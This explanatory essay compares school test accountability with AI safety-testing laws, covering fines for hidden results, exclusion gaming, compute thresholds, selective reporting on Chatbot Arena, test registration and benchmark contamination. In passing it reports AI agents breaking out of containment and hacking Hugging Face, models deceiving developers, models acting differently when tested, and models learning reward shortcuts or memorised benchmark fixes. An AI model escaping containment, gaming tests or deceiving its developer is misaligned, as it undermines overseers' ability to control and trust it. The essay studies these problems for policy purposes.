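Imagine that reporting a bad result honestly would delay a release and cost the developer $50 million. If it hides the result, there is a 10% chance that the regulator will find out. Considering money alone, hiding pays unless the fine is more than $500 million:

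fine needed = cost of reporting honestly ÷ chance of detection

California's maximum fine of $1 million is tiny by this measure, but developers there face no penalty for honestly reporting a bad result, so a small fine may be enough. If the state gained the power to block releases and kept the same fines, some developers would have a strong financial incentive to lie. The EU can already block a model, but its maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion. Audits also help by raising the chance of detection. If that chance rose from 10% to 50%, the fine needed in the example would fall from $500 million to $100 million.

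A developer that never looks for a danger can truthfully say it found none. Rules against false reports therefore work properly only if developers also have a duty to test well.

### How strong the stakes should be

South Carolina is perhaps the best argument for strong stakes. Schools in the two lowest categories all had to write improvement plans with an outside team and could get the same specialist help. The Unsatisfactory schools differed mainly in facing the threat of new leadership, restructuring or a state takeover, and their pupils did better in later life. The plans and the help seem to have achieved more when backed by a serious threat. The case for strong stakes may be even stronger for AI, because a developer can earn billions of dollars from a new model and could treat a small fine as a cost of doing business.

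The economist Burton Weisbrod (2025) argues for weak stakes in *Incentives in K-12 Education*. He contends that strong rewards backfire when officials can measure only part of what they want and people can easily game that part. He gives the example of the US Congress that critics in 2014 called the least productive in history because it had passed so few bills. Nobody proposed paying members for each bill they passed, since they could have split each law into many small ones. Weisbrod accepts that negligible rewards probably have little or no effect, and he calls the evidence on whether the dangers of strong rewards outweigh their benefits scarce and anecdotal. His reasoning still fits AI evaluations well, because a few hundred test tasks cover only a small part of what a model might do.

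Bonus schemes for teachers suggest that the quality of the measure can matter more than the size of the reward. In Nashville, teachers could earn $5,000 to $15,000 for raising their pupils' scores, but the average effect size was only 0.04. An experiment in rural India paid bonuses averaging about 3% of salary and used tests designed to cover both basic and more advanced skills. The effect size there was 0.19, and it was 0.14 in science and social studies, which earned no bonus. The gains in those two subjects are a good sign that the improvement was partly real. However, teachers in the two places worked in very different conditions, and the National Research Council warns that results from abroad may not apply to American schools.

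Lawmakers can take both arguments seriously by attaching the heaviest penalties to what they can measure best. An inspector with access to a developer's records can determine fairly reliably whether the developer ran a test and reported the result truthfully, but how dangerous the model is is much harder to measure. This suggests large fines for skipped tests and false reports. After a bad result, the government would first require safeguards and a second test by outsiders, and would block the release only if that test confirmed a serious danger.

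### Finding out whether AI laws work

It is too early to know whether testing laws have changed what AI developers do. California's law is less than a year old, and the EU has been able to enforce its testing duty only since August. The withdrawal of Anthropic's two models in June showed that a government can stop a release, but the government used export controls, so the case is poor evidence about the effects of a testing duty.

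Researchers will also have fewer comparisons than they had for schools. Hanushek and Raymond could use 348 measurements of score growth from 42 states. Only a few companies build the most capable models, and most of them sell in both Europe and California, so the same laws start applying to them at about the same time. Researchers could compare developers just above and just below the laws' size thresholds, but there may be only a handful of companies on either side.

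Dee and Jacob could measure the effect of No Child Left Behind because NAEP had been testing pupils for years before it, but their eighth-grade reading estimate was shaky because they had few earlier results. Illinois will start requiring audits in January 2028, so anyone who wants to measure the audits' effect needs to start recording now how much testing developers do, how hard they try to find dangers and how often a result changes a release.

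## Deciding which models must be tested

A government that attaches consequences to a test must decide whose results count. Suppose 60 of a school's 100 pupils would pass and 40 would fail. If the school gets 15 of the 40 exempted, 60 of the remaining 85 pass, and the pass rate rises from 60% to 71% without any pupil learning more. This is exclusion gaming, which means improving a result by leaving out likely low performers or unfavourable results. An AI developer could do much the same by keeping a dangerous model or a bad test run outside the law's reporting requirements.

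### Pupils who did not count

Florida introduced a new state test in 1996–97 and used it to identify low-performing schools. Pupils in most disability categories did not count towards a school's result. In *Accountability, Ability and Disability*, Figlio and Getzler (2002) investigated whether schools responded by classifying more pupils as disabled. They used 4.3 million yearly pupil records from six large counties, covering 1991–92 to 1998–99. They compared each pupil's records across years, so changes in which children attended the schools could not explain their findings.

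After the test was introduced, a pupil's chance of being in a test-exempt disability category rose by 5.6 percentage points, a very large increase relative to the average of 8.9% over the whole period. But the share of pupils in these categories had already been growing, from 7.3% in 1991–92 to 8.8% in the last year before the test, and it reached 10.8% by 1998–99. A simple before-and-after comparison attributes to the test some growth that would probably have happened anyway.

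Figlio and Getzler therefore added time trends to the analysis. The table gives the estimated rise in percentage points. Poor pupils here are those eligible for free school lunches.

| Allowance for existing trends | Better-off pupils | Poor pupils |
|---|---|---|
| None, six counties | 3.6 | 7.4 |
| One trend for everyone, six counties | 1.0 | 4.9 |
| A separate trend for each group, six counties | 0.9 | 4.8 |
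| A separate trend for each group, two counties | 1.2 | 2.8 |

Adjusting for the trends removed most of the effect for better-off pupils, but much less of it for poor ones. The two counties in the last row also had scores from another test. In those counties, pupils with low mathematics scores the year before were the most likely to move into an exempt category, especially at schools with many poor pupils.

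The timing of the moves is perhaps better evidence. Fourth grade was the first year in which a pupil's score could hurt the school. Among poor pupils not yet classified as disabled, the share who entered an exempt category between third and fourth grade rose from 3.3% to 3.8% after the test was introduced. Better-off pupils showed no such rise, and neither group showed a reliable change at the other grades examined. The half-point rise is far smaller than 5.6, but it is hard to explain by anything other than the test.

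Cullen and Reback (2006) used a different way to separate gaming from ordinary growth in *Tinkering Toward Accolades*, a study of Texas schools. A school's rating depended on its weakest group of pupils, so the school gained most by exempting pupils from that group. They compared groups within the same school and found that exemption rates were up to 14% higher for Black pupils, and up to 7% higher for Hispanic pupils, in years when those pupils were doing worse than their schoolmates. These are relative increases, so a 14% rise would raise a 20% exemption rate to about 23%. Schools exempted pupils through special education placements, and absences also rose.

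Cullen and Reback called this a "moderate degree of strategic behavior". Haney (2000) made a stronger claim in *The Myth of the Texas Miracle in Education*. He reported that the number of tenth-grade test-takers in special education, whose scores did not count, nearly doubled between 1994 and 1998, and he attributed a substantial part of the rise in the state's pass rates to such exclusions. Haney had been an expert witness against Texas in a lawsuit over the tests. The doubling does not show how many of those pupils schools moved to improve their ratings, which is what Cullen and Reback tried to measure.

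Even a clerical rule could exclude a pupil from the count. Texas left out pupils who had recently moved into a district, identifying them by matching spring test papers to autumn enrolment records. Until 1997, a boy whose school entered him as Juan Garcia in the autumn and John Garcia in the spring looked like a newcomer, so the state didn't count his score. Mobility exemptions fell sharply once the state fixed the matching.

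### Suspensions and missing pupils

A school can also keep a pupil away on test day. *Testing, Crime and Punishment*, David Figlio's study of school discipline in Florida, found that schools gave low-scoring pupils longer suspensions than high-scoring pupils for similar offences around the time of the tests. Cullen and Reback note that the pattern was stronger in the tested grades. An early version of Figlio's study also found that low-scoring pupils got fewer and shorter suspensions in the weeks of cramming before the tests, when a school would want them in class.

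Some schools in England have removed weak pupils from their rolls. A secondary school's exam results cover the pupils on its roll in January of their final GCSE year, so a pupil who leaves before then doesn't count. Ofsted, the school inspectorate, calls it "off-rolling" when a school removes a pupil without a formal exclusion, or presses the parents to do so, mainly for the school's benefit. It counted more than 19,000 pupils who left their state secondary school between January 2016 and January 2017, as they were entering their final GCSE year. About half did not reappear at another state school.

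That figure is an upper limit on off-rolling, because some of those families had moved abroad or chosen private or home schooling. Since 2019, Ofsted has told inspectors that a school they catch off-rolling will probably get the lowest grade for its leadership. This gives schools a reason to keep pupils whatever their expected exam results.

### Schools chose the cheapest exit

Florida later showed what happens when one way of keeping pupils out of a school's results becomes expensive. From 1999 it graded schools from A to F. Pupils at a school that got two Fs in four years could take vouchers, which moved public money with them to a private school or a better public one. The grade excluded pupils in most disability categories and those who had spent less than two years in a programme for learners of English.

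Chakrabarti (2011), in *Vouchers, Responses, and the Test-Taking Population*, compared schools that narrowly received an F with schools that narrowly avoided one. All of them had missed the state's minimum in reading and mathematics, so the grade depended on whether at least half of the pupils reached the required level in writing. Schools near that cutoff were otherwise very similar, but only those below it faced the threat of vouchers.

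In the first year, the threatened schools put an extra 0.31% of their total enrolment into the exempt language category in fourth grade and an extra 0.36% in third grade. In a school of 600 pupils, that is about two children in each grade. A fourth grader in this category was also exempt from the fifth-grade test the following year. Chakrabarti found no increase in disability classification, even in categories such as learning disability, where schools had the most discretion.

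The likely reason is that classifying a pupil as disabled was difficult and expensive for the school. It needed the approval of parents and a group of experts, and then had to provide extra services. Florida had also begun to offer every disabled pupil a voucher, so the school risked losing the pupil and the funding. Figlio and Getzler had found plenty of disability reclassification in the same state a few years earlier, before schools faced that risk. The two studies used different methods and schools, but together they suggest that making one exemption more difficult or expensive to use can lead schools to exploit an easier one.

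### The 95% rule

No Child Left Behind closed two of these loopholes by counting most pupils with disabilities and requiring schools to test 95% of each group. Under the 95% rule, the school in the example at the start of this section could keep only 5 failing pupils away, which would raise its pass rate to 60 out of 95, or 63%, instead of 71%.

Participation was usually well above 95% under the law, so the rule did much of what Congress wanted. But a group's results counted separately only if the group reached a minimum size, which each state chose. The Associated Press calculated in 2006 that this left about 1.9 million pupils, or one in 14, out of the results for their racial group, though they still counted in the school's total. The rule also did not detect off-rolling, because it covered only pupils still enrolled at the school.

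Counting every pupil's score can also encourage schools to classify stronger pupils as disabled. Figlio and Getzler predicted that schools would do this to raise the disabled group's pass rate, and gave the example of a high-achieving pupil with mild dyslexia. Chakrabarti and Schwartz (2013), in *Unintended Consequences of School Accountability Policies*, gave a similar warning about New York City, which awarded schools extra credit for progress among pupils with special needs. They still considered the city's system better than Florida's, because it gave schools no reason to keep weak pupils' scores from counting.

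The rule worked worst when parents refused. In 2015 about a fifth of eligible pupils in New York State sat out the tests in grades 3 to 8, most of them in protest against testing. Federal officials warned New York and several other states but did not withdraw the money. Doing so would have punished schools for a choice that families had made.

The Every Student Succeeds Act kept the 95% requirement and let states decide what should happen to schools that miss it. But a state must now calculate a school's proficiency rate by dividing the number of proficient pupils by at least 95% of all those who should have taken the test. If 80 of 100 pupils take it and 60 pass, 15 of the 20 missing pupils in effect count as failures, and the school's rate is 63% (60 out of 95) rather than 75% (60 out of 80).

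### Models that fall outside the AI laws

The three American state laws share their main definitions, so the bill text from the Illinois General Assembly is a good guide to which models the laws don't cover.

The main way for a developer to avoid testing is to keep a model below the threshold of 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so splitting training into a small first stage and a huge second one doesn't lower it. But the definition does not mention the computation used to generate training data. If a company uses 3 × 10^26 operations to train a large model, then 5 × 10^25 to train a smaller one on the large model's answers, the smaller model may have learned much of what the larger one can do, yet it appears to fall outside the law. The EU's AI Act addresses this more directly, since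 its recitals include synthetic data generation in the count.

A company below the $500 million revenue threshold is exempt from the main duties, however powerful its model is. It must still report critical incidents and publish a basic transparency report, with items such as the model's release date and intended uses.

A company doesn't have to publish a transparency report for a model it uses only internally, though it still sends the state confidential summaries. It also doesn't have to publish one when it gives outsiders a model mainly for research, development or evaluation. This second exemption is useful because it lets safety researchers examine a model before release, but a developer could misuse it by calling a six-month trial with 50 corporate customers an evaluation.

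Finally, the developer's own framework explains how it decides when an updated model is "substantially modified" and needs a new report. A model that improves by 2 percentage points a month on a hacking test gains 24 points in a year. If the developer judges each update separately, it might never find one large enough to report.

The EU's rules have similar exceptions but a lower computing threshold. The AI Act generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The voluntary code also allows lighter duties for a model that is at least as safe as an earlier one, and developers can use quick benchmarks as part of the evidence for this. These benchmarks make the process cheaper but may not cover a new danger.

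Incident reporting requirements also have exclusions. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. California said the incident did not meet its law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The Illinois bill also sets a narrow threshold. Three of its four kinds of critical incident involve death, injury or the harm from a catastrophic risk, and the fourth involves a model deceiving its own developer in a way that materially increases that risk.

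Herbosch (2026) concluded in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the same event was reportable in Europe, though future ones may not be. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law. This case would be hard to call deliberate avoidance, since the company wanted broader rules.

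### Powerful models below the threshold

The computing threshold may already be missing some of the most capable models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. Anthropic later clarified that this figure includes training after the first stage, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The figure therefore seems to cover the same stages as the legal definition.

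Under the state laws, a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations is not a frontier model, so its developer does not have to publish a transparency report on it, include it in the framework or report incidents involving it. Anthropic is still a frontier developer if it has trained even one model above the threshold, and given its revenue, it has the full set of duties for that model. A commenter on backslashN's post pointed out that Kaplan's statement is compatible with Anthropic's strongest models being above the threshold. In the EU, the same 8 × 10^25 model would be well over the 10^25 threshold and presumed to pose systemic risk.

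Nothing suggests that Anthropic kept its models small to avoid the law. Computing power is expensive, so every developer has a commercial reason to use less of it. Anthropic also publishes safety assessments of its major models whether or not a law requires them. The gap is in the law and would exist even if every developer behaved perfectly.

Figlio and Getzler's evidence of deliberate avoidance was a jump in reclassification just before the first tested grade. For AI, it would be suspicious if many models were trained with about 9 × 10^25 operations and very few with just over 10^26, or if a company stopped training early and moved the rest of the work into generating data. Outsiders can't look for these patterns now because most developers don't publish exact figures for each model.

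The gap will probably widen. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations today, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. More models will therefore come under the law, but if the training compute needed for a given ability halves each year, a model that takes 1.5 × 10^26 operations this year could be followed next year by an equally dangerous one that takes 7.5 × 10^25, which no state law would cover. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, but these would take effect only if the legislature adopted them.

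### Testing 27 versions and publishing one

A developer can also exclude results without excluding a model. On Chatbot Arena, the best-known public ranking of AI models in 2025, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and voted for the better answer. The site turned the votes into ratings. Developers could enter unreleased versions under code names, see their ratings and choose which to publish.

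Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, counted 27 private versions that Meta tested in the lead-up to releasing its Llama 4 models that April. They also showed how much a rating could depend on luck by entering two identical copies of one model, which got ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between.

The more versions of a model a developer tests, the higher its best rating is likely to be, even if no version is better than the others. If a developer tests 27 equally good versions, and each rating is typically off by about 8 points because of chance, the highest rating will on average be about 16 points too high.

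Meta advertised the rating of an experimental chat version of Llama 4, which ranked second in the arena. When the arena tested the version Meta had released to the public, it ranked 32nd. That gap is far too large to come from luck alone, and is much more likely to come from tuning the experimental version to please the arena's voters.

The arena replied that the study contained factual errors. It argued that any developer could submit as many versions as it liked, so those that submitted fewer were not treated unfairly, and that it made no sense to list models the public couldn't use. This reply has some merit. Trying many versions is a normal way to improve a product, and votes cast after release gradually correct a rating inflated by luck, although they do not correct for tuning a model to voters' tastes. The arena tightened its policies after the Llama 4 episode and said it would revise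 how it chose which models to show voters, as the study had recommended, but it kept private testing.

The state laws passed since then would not stop a similar practice in safety testing. The Illinois bill, for example, does not require a transparency report to state how many other versions the developer tried or how often it ran each test. Suppose an unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing a safety test by luck. If a developer tests 20 equally unsafe versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 88%:

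1 − 0.9^20 = 0.88

A developer should still be free to try 20 versions and release the one that seems safest. It should then test that version again with new questions and publish the second result, because it used the first result to choose the version.

### Covering models by what they can do

The most direct way to close the computing gap is to cover models according to their abilities. A regulator could require a short screening test for every new model, of any size, from a large developer. Any model that scored at least as high as the weakest model already covered would go through the full process. The EU already has part of this system, since the Commission can add a model below the threshold to the systemic-risk class. But someone first has to notice that the model is dangerous, and its developer has little reason to volunteer that information.

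Another possible measure is pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories use loss and other measurements to set voluntary limits on progress. A legal threshold based on loss would cover an efficient model trained with too little computing power to reach a computing threshold. However, pretraining loss is measured before reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns to write code or solve scientific problems, so a developer could keep a model's loss above the threshold and add dangerous skills afterwards.

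A simpler rule would cover every model from any company that already counts as a large frontier developer, much as No Child Left Behind counted nearly every pupil. The screening test would still be useful, because running a full set of tests on a tiny model that only transcribes speech would be wasteful. Although the rule would not address small companies with powerful models, it would remove the advantage of keeping a model just under the threshold.

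### Registering tests in advance

Selective reporting needs another remedy, such as the trial registration used in medicine. Researchers now usually have to register a clinical trial and its main outcome before the trial starts, so that they can't quietly drop a disappointing result or pick a better-looking outcome later. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined large American heart-disease trials. Before 2000, 17 of 30 reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. After 2000, when registration became standard for these trials, only 2 of 25 did. Other things changed over the same years, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

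An AI developer could register each model when serious training begins, and each planned test before it is run. The entry for a test would state the version of the model, the number of attempts it gets and the score that would trigger further safeguards. The developer's computers could log every run automatically. Developers would need to be able to amend an entry, because testers often discover halfway through that better instructions or tools bring out more of a model's ability. Dating each amendment and giving a reason for it would help an inspector distinguish these improvements from changes made to get a more favorable score. The register could be confidential, since competitors have less need for these details than the regulator does.

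Registration would also let a regulator see which results are missing, which it must know before it can count them against the developer. The Every Student Succeeds Act treats most absent pupils as if they had failed. A dangerous-capability test would instead treat each missing attempt as if the model had succeeded. Suppose a developer plans 500 attempts at a hacking task but reports only 440, of which 40 succeeded. The reported success rate is 9%. If the 60 missing attempts count as successes, the rate is 100 out of 500, or 20%. If safeguards were required at 15%, the developer would have to find the missing results or add the safeguards.

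This could be harsh on a developer whose servers had crashed, so the law should allow time to repeat the attempts. Otherwise, the rule seems fairer for AI than for schools, because a developer can almost always run its model again, while a school can't force a family to send a child in on test day.

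## Writing a test that rewards real improvement

Once a government requires a test, schools and AI developers will look for the easiest way to raise their scores. This pressure is useful if the easiest way is to teach the pupils or train the model well, but if it is to practise a few dozen likely questions, scores will rise and little else will change.

### Kinds of test preparation

Koretz (2015), in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*, classifies the ways teachers respond to pressure for higher scores. The table uses his classification.

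| Response | Example | Does it inflate scores? |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching more | An extra hour of mathematics a week | No |
| Working harder | Marking homework more thoroughly | No |
| Teaching better | A clearer way to explain fractions | No |
| Reallocation | Moving lessons from untested topics to tested ones | Often |
| Coaching | Practising the test's format, or learning tricks for it | Usually |
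| Cheating | Correcting pupils' answer sheets | Yes |

Reallocation is the hardest to judge. If a school cuts history to make room for mathematics, its pupils learn less history, but their mathematics scores still accurately reflect how much mathematics they know. If the school instead drops geometry because the mathematics test is mostly algebra, a high score will wrongly suggest that the pupils know geometry too. Even this can be an improvement if the tested topics are more important than the dropped ones.

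Coaching teaches pupils to exploit details of a test that have nothing to do with the subject. Koretz describes a preparation book for the Massachusetts tests that advised pupils to memorise common solutions to Pythagoras's theorem, such as the triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5. A pupil who has done so can write down 5 when given sides of 3 and 4, but may not know what to do with sides of 4 and 6. Coaching is occasionally justified, because a very unusual format could make pupils score below their real ability.

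Reallocation and coaching need different solutions. After reallocation, a pupil may be able to do everything on the test, but we can't assume they can do what the test leaves out. Coaching can let a pupil answer a question correctly without having the skill it was meant to test. Test writers can reduce the score gains from reallocation by covering more topics, and those from coaching by varying how the questions look.

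### Why alignment does not prevent inflation

States publish standards that list what pupils should learn in each grade, and a test is "aligned" if its questions match those standards. People often defend teaching to the test by arguing that preparing pupils for an aligned test just means teaching what the state wants them to learn. Koretz told Education Week (2008) that the belief in alignment as a "cure-all" was among the most common misconceptions about testing.

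Suppose a domain has 100 skills, and the test covers the same 20 every year. A pupil knows 10 of the tested skills and 40 of the others. The teacher notices the pattern and drills the tested skills until the pupil knows 16 of them.

| | Tested skills known, out of 20 | Other skills known, out of 80 | Test score | Mastery of the domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before drilling | 10 | 40 | 50% | 50% |
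| After drilling | 16 | 40 | 80% | 56% |
| After drilling that displaces other lessons | 16 | 34 | 80% | 50% |

The score rises by 30 points while mastery rises by 6. In the last row, the pupil also forgets or never learns six of the other skills, so there is no overall gain despite the higher score. Yet all 20 tested skills are in the state's standards, so the test and the drilling are both fully aligned with them. If the test drew a new random 20 from the 100 skills each year, the pupil in the second row could expect to score 56%.

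In *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores*, Koretz (2005) advised policymakers to do more than align their tests. Other steps included redesigning the tests to limit score inflation, setting targets that schools could reach, using several measures and leaving room for professional judgement.

The standards can also cover less than people want to know. Koretz describes an employer in the Virginia suburbs of Washington who hires school leavers from Virginia, Maryland and the District of Columbia. The three places had different standards, but the employer needs the same mathematics from everyone. One Massachusetts standard required tenth graders to find the volume of a box when given the formula, and the questions usually described a full box. Pupils taking Singapore's test at the end of sixth grade had to compare boxes of different sizes that were only partly full, without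 being given the formula. A state could align its test perfectly with the Massachusetts standard and still learn little about whether its pupils can use volume in real life.

### Questions that came back every year

Real tests have been about as predictable as the one in the example. *The roots of score inflation* (Holcombe, Jennings and Koretz, 2013) examined mathematics tests that New York and Massachusetts gave from 2006 to 2008. Over the three years, New York's eighth-grade test covered only 58% of the state's standards, while the Massachusetts test covered 90%.

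The tests covered some standards far more often than others. New York tested one eighth-grade algebra standard, on angles formed by parallel lines, six times in four years. It never tested another, on representing numerical information in arithmetic, algebra and graphs. Nothing in the state's curriculum document indicated that the first was more important, but anyone who read the old tests could see that it mattered more for the test.

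The questions on a given standard also tended to look alike. One of New York's most frequently tested standards covered applying percentages to things like tax, interest and sale prices. Of the 12 questions on it in five years, 11 took one of two forms. In the first, the pupil had to find a percentage of a number, such as 20% of $60. In the second, the pupil also had to add the result to the original number or subtract it, as in finding the price of a $60 coat after a 20% discount. A pupil who had drilled both forms might still be unable to work out the original price of a coat that costs $48 after a 20% discount.

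Another standard required pupils to compare numbers in scientific notation. Over four years, the test had five questions on this standard, and four of them listed four numbers, such as 3.2 × 10^5 and 4.8 × 10^5, and asked for the largest. Koretz points out that pupils could answer these without knowing what an exponent is. They only had to pick the option with the largest raised number and, if two were tied, the one with the larger number in front.

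These patterns show that teachers could exploit the tests, and there is evidence that many did. Jennings and Bearak found in 2014 that pupils' results improved more on the content that had carried the most weight in earlier years. This suggests that teaching followed the test, though it does not prove coaching, because some pupils may have truly mastered that content.

Test authors had sensible reasons for reusing similar questions. Adapting an old question is cheaper and quicker than writing a new one, and teachers and parents protest when an important test contains surprises. Similar questions also make it easier to compare one year's scores with the next. But these comparisons are useful only if the questions still measure the same thing after schools have practised them. According to Koretz, a 2004 study found that people did better on close variants of a question than on questions that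 had similar content but looked less like it.

Chalkbeat's *Looking for the culprits behind tests' dropping standards* reported in 2010 that New York officials had eventually asked the testing company McGraw-Hill for broader and less predictable tests. The mathematics test had already become broader that year, but the English test had not.

### The economics of rewarding what is measured

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled a worker who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, a larger bonus for the measured ones draws effort away from the others. The best bonus may therefore be small or zero, even when the employer can measure the rewarded task accurately. One of their examples was a teacher who earns more for higher test scores and so neglects students' curiosity and creative thinking. Their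 reasoning supports Weisbrod's case for weak stakes, but it also suggests another solution, measuring more of what matters.

Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, adapt this model to AI benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks that developers use to compare models. The benchmark's designer takes the place of the employer, and the developer takes the place of the worker. Most benchmarks average their questions equally, as if each were worth the same. Haupt and colleagues instead ask how much weight each question should get if developers will train their models to raise the total. For a benchmark with a single question, the best weight is:

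v = xw ÷ (x + rs)

- v is the weight the question gets in the score.
- w is how much society values better performance on it.
- x is how easily the developer can improve that performance. It is large when training is cheap and effective.
- r is how much the developer dislikes risk.
- s is the variance of the result, meaning how much it changes by chance between training runs or tests.

The formula gives the weight that maximizes a benefit minus two costs. A weight of v leads the developer to improve performance by xv, which is worth wxv to society. The developer's effort costs xv²/2. The developer also bears the risk of a bad score through chance alone, which is equivalent to a cost of rsv²/2.

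Suppose w is 10, x is 4, r is 2 and s is 3. The best weight is 40 ÷ (4 + 6) = 4, well below the question's value to society, 10. If the designer made the result more reliable, lowering s to 0.5, the best weight would rise to 40 ÷ (4 + 1) = 8. A question with no social value has a w of 0 and should get no weight, however easy it is to improve.

With many questions, x becomes a table showing which kinds of training improve performance on which questions together. Haupt and colleagues estimated value, ease of improvement and noise for the questions in a well-known collection of tests, though they did not try to calculate ideal weights for a real benchmark. They based value on a survey that asked 1,500 workers which tasks they wanted AI to do or help with. Few of the questions depended much on the kinds of work that workers wanted improved, and the mathematics questions depended on them particularly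 little. Training on worked examples was the easiest way to improve performance on about half of the questions, so an equally weighted score would steer developers towards that kind of training.

These findings are a demonstration, not a guide to safety tests. Haupt and colleagues acknowledge that workers' wishes do not cover risks to the public. The models they used also had at most 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. A regulator would have to estimate each question's value from the harm that better performance could prevent, and experts would disagree about many of those estimates.

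The model also assumes that a better result on a question is what society wants, which is a serious weakness for accountability. If a developer can raise the result with little effort by memorising the answer, x is large, and the formula gives the question more weight when it should get less. A designer can correct for this by lowering w for questions that are easy to coach, but must first identify them.

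### How developers prepare a model for a test

Most of the responses to testing that Koretz classifies have an equivalent in AI. More training on varied, good data is like more and better teaching. Three other kinds of preparation are more likely to inflate scores.

Contamination means that a model's training data includes test questions, their answers or close variants. It has a similar effect to cheating but often happens by accident, because developers train models on huge amounts of internet text and many tests are online. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. When researchers hid one of the answer options, GPT-4 could fill it in for 57% of the questions, far more often than chance would explain.

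A developer can also train on look-alike tasks without seeing the test, which is the AI version of reallocation. Suppose a cyberattack evaluation always asks the model to find a string of text hidden on a vulnerable computer. The developer could train the model on 50,000 generated puzzles of that kind. The model would probably improve at real hacking too, but it would improve more at the puzzles. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, explains that this kind of specialisation can continue even if nobody leaks any questions, because the developer only needs to know what sort of task is coming.

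Tuning a model to a format is closer to coaching. The developer might train it to give a one-letter answer to every multiple-choice question, or to write in the style the graders prefer. The experimental version of Llama 4 that did so well on Chatbot Arena was probably an example. As in schools, some of this is reasonable, because a model that gives the right answer in a form the scoring program can't read will get a misleadingly low score.

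### Why OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024, is a well-documented case of a worn-out AI test. It has 500 programming problems from 12 open-source projects. Each problem comes from a report of a real bug that somebody has already fixed. The model is given the report and the code from before the fix, and must write its own fix. A program runs checks that the model can't see, and the model gets credit only if its code passes all of them.

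Developers reported the results when they released new models, and OpenAI also tracked this kind of ability under its safety framework. But OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) announced that the company would stop reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended that others stop too.

One reason was that many of the problems were unfair. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six experienced engineers reviewing each one. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The most common flaw was a check that required a particular detail the bug report never mentioned. In one problem, the checks would fail unless the model had created a function called `get_annotation`, although other solutions would have fixed the bug just as well. In other problems, the checks covered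 extra bugs that the report hadn't described.

OpenAI had tried to prevent this by having three engineers review each of 1,699 problems before it chose the 500. Even so, the audit found flaws in about 82 of the 500. A model that solved all the problems except those would score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, up only six points in six months, so there was little room left to tell good models apart.

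The other reason was contamination. OpenAI had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 rounds. All three could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for at least some tasks. Gemini did so for one problem after being told only its ID number.

The two faults made each other worse, because a check that requires a name the problem doesn't mention is nearly impossible to pass by skill but easy for a model that remembers the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, it recalled that a later version of the software had added a setting called `edit_only`, which the hidden checks required but the bug report did not clearly ask for.

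OpenAI did not estimate how many points contamination added to each model's score, and a model that remembers a fix might have been able to solve the problem without that memory. But Epoch AI, an independent research organisation that runs the benchmark itself, reached a similar verdict on the test, which its page *SWE-bench Verified* labels "Flawed".

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, in which it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. It also said it would invest more in tests that experts write privately and that trained reviewers grade, though it acknowledged that these take far more resources.

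### How quickly models adapt to a test

SWE-bench Verified stayed useful for about 18 months. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., 2026), an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that AI tests lose their usefulness unusually easily because "nothing stands between evaluation and the model's adaptation to game it". To game a school test, a teacher has to study it, find a pattern and change the lessons, and many don't bother. According to the essay, an AI model adapts without anyone having to understand the test.

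This describes some kinds of training well. In reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's attempts and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the developer uses a benchmark, or thousands of tasks like it, to provide those scores, the model will learn any shortcut that raises them, even if nobody has noticed the shortcut. Gasser and colleagues also cite OpenAI's and Meta's own reports that benchmark questions had ended up in the training data of GPT-4 and Llama 2.

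But they go too far in claiming that models absorb the lessons of an evaluation "while they are being evaluated". Running a test does not normally change a model. A model may recognise a test and behave differently during it, but it learns from the test only if somebody later trains it on the questions, the results or similar tasks. Because this adaptation depends on the developer, a law can address it by imposing duties on the developer. For example, it could forbid training on a regulator's questions and require records of the training data so that an inspector could check.

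AI developers can adapt to a test faster than schools can, though. Koretz expected that a school test might need two or three rounds before some of its patterns became apparent. A developer can generate look-alike tasks and train on them within weeks. Gasser and colleagues therefore recommend that every major evaluation carry an expiry date, after which it is invalid unless someone has shown that it still works. They also list warning signs for regulators, such as a sudden jump to near-perfect scores, or scores that improve while real-world results do not.

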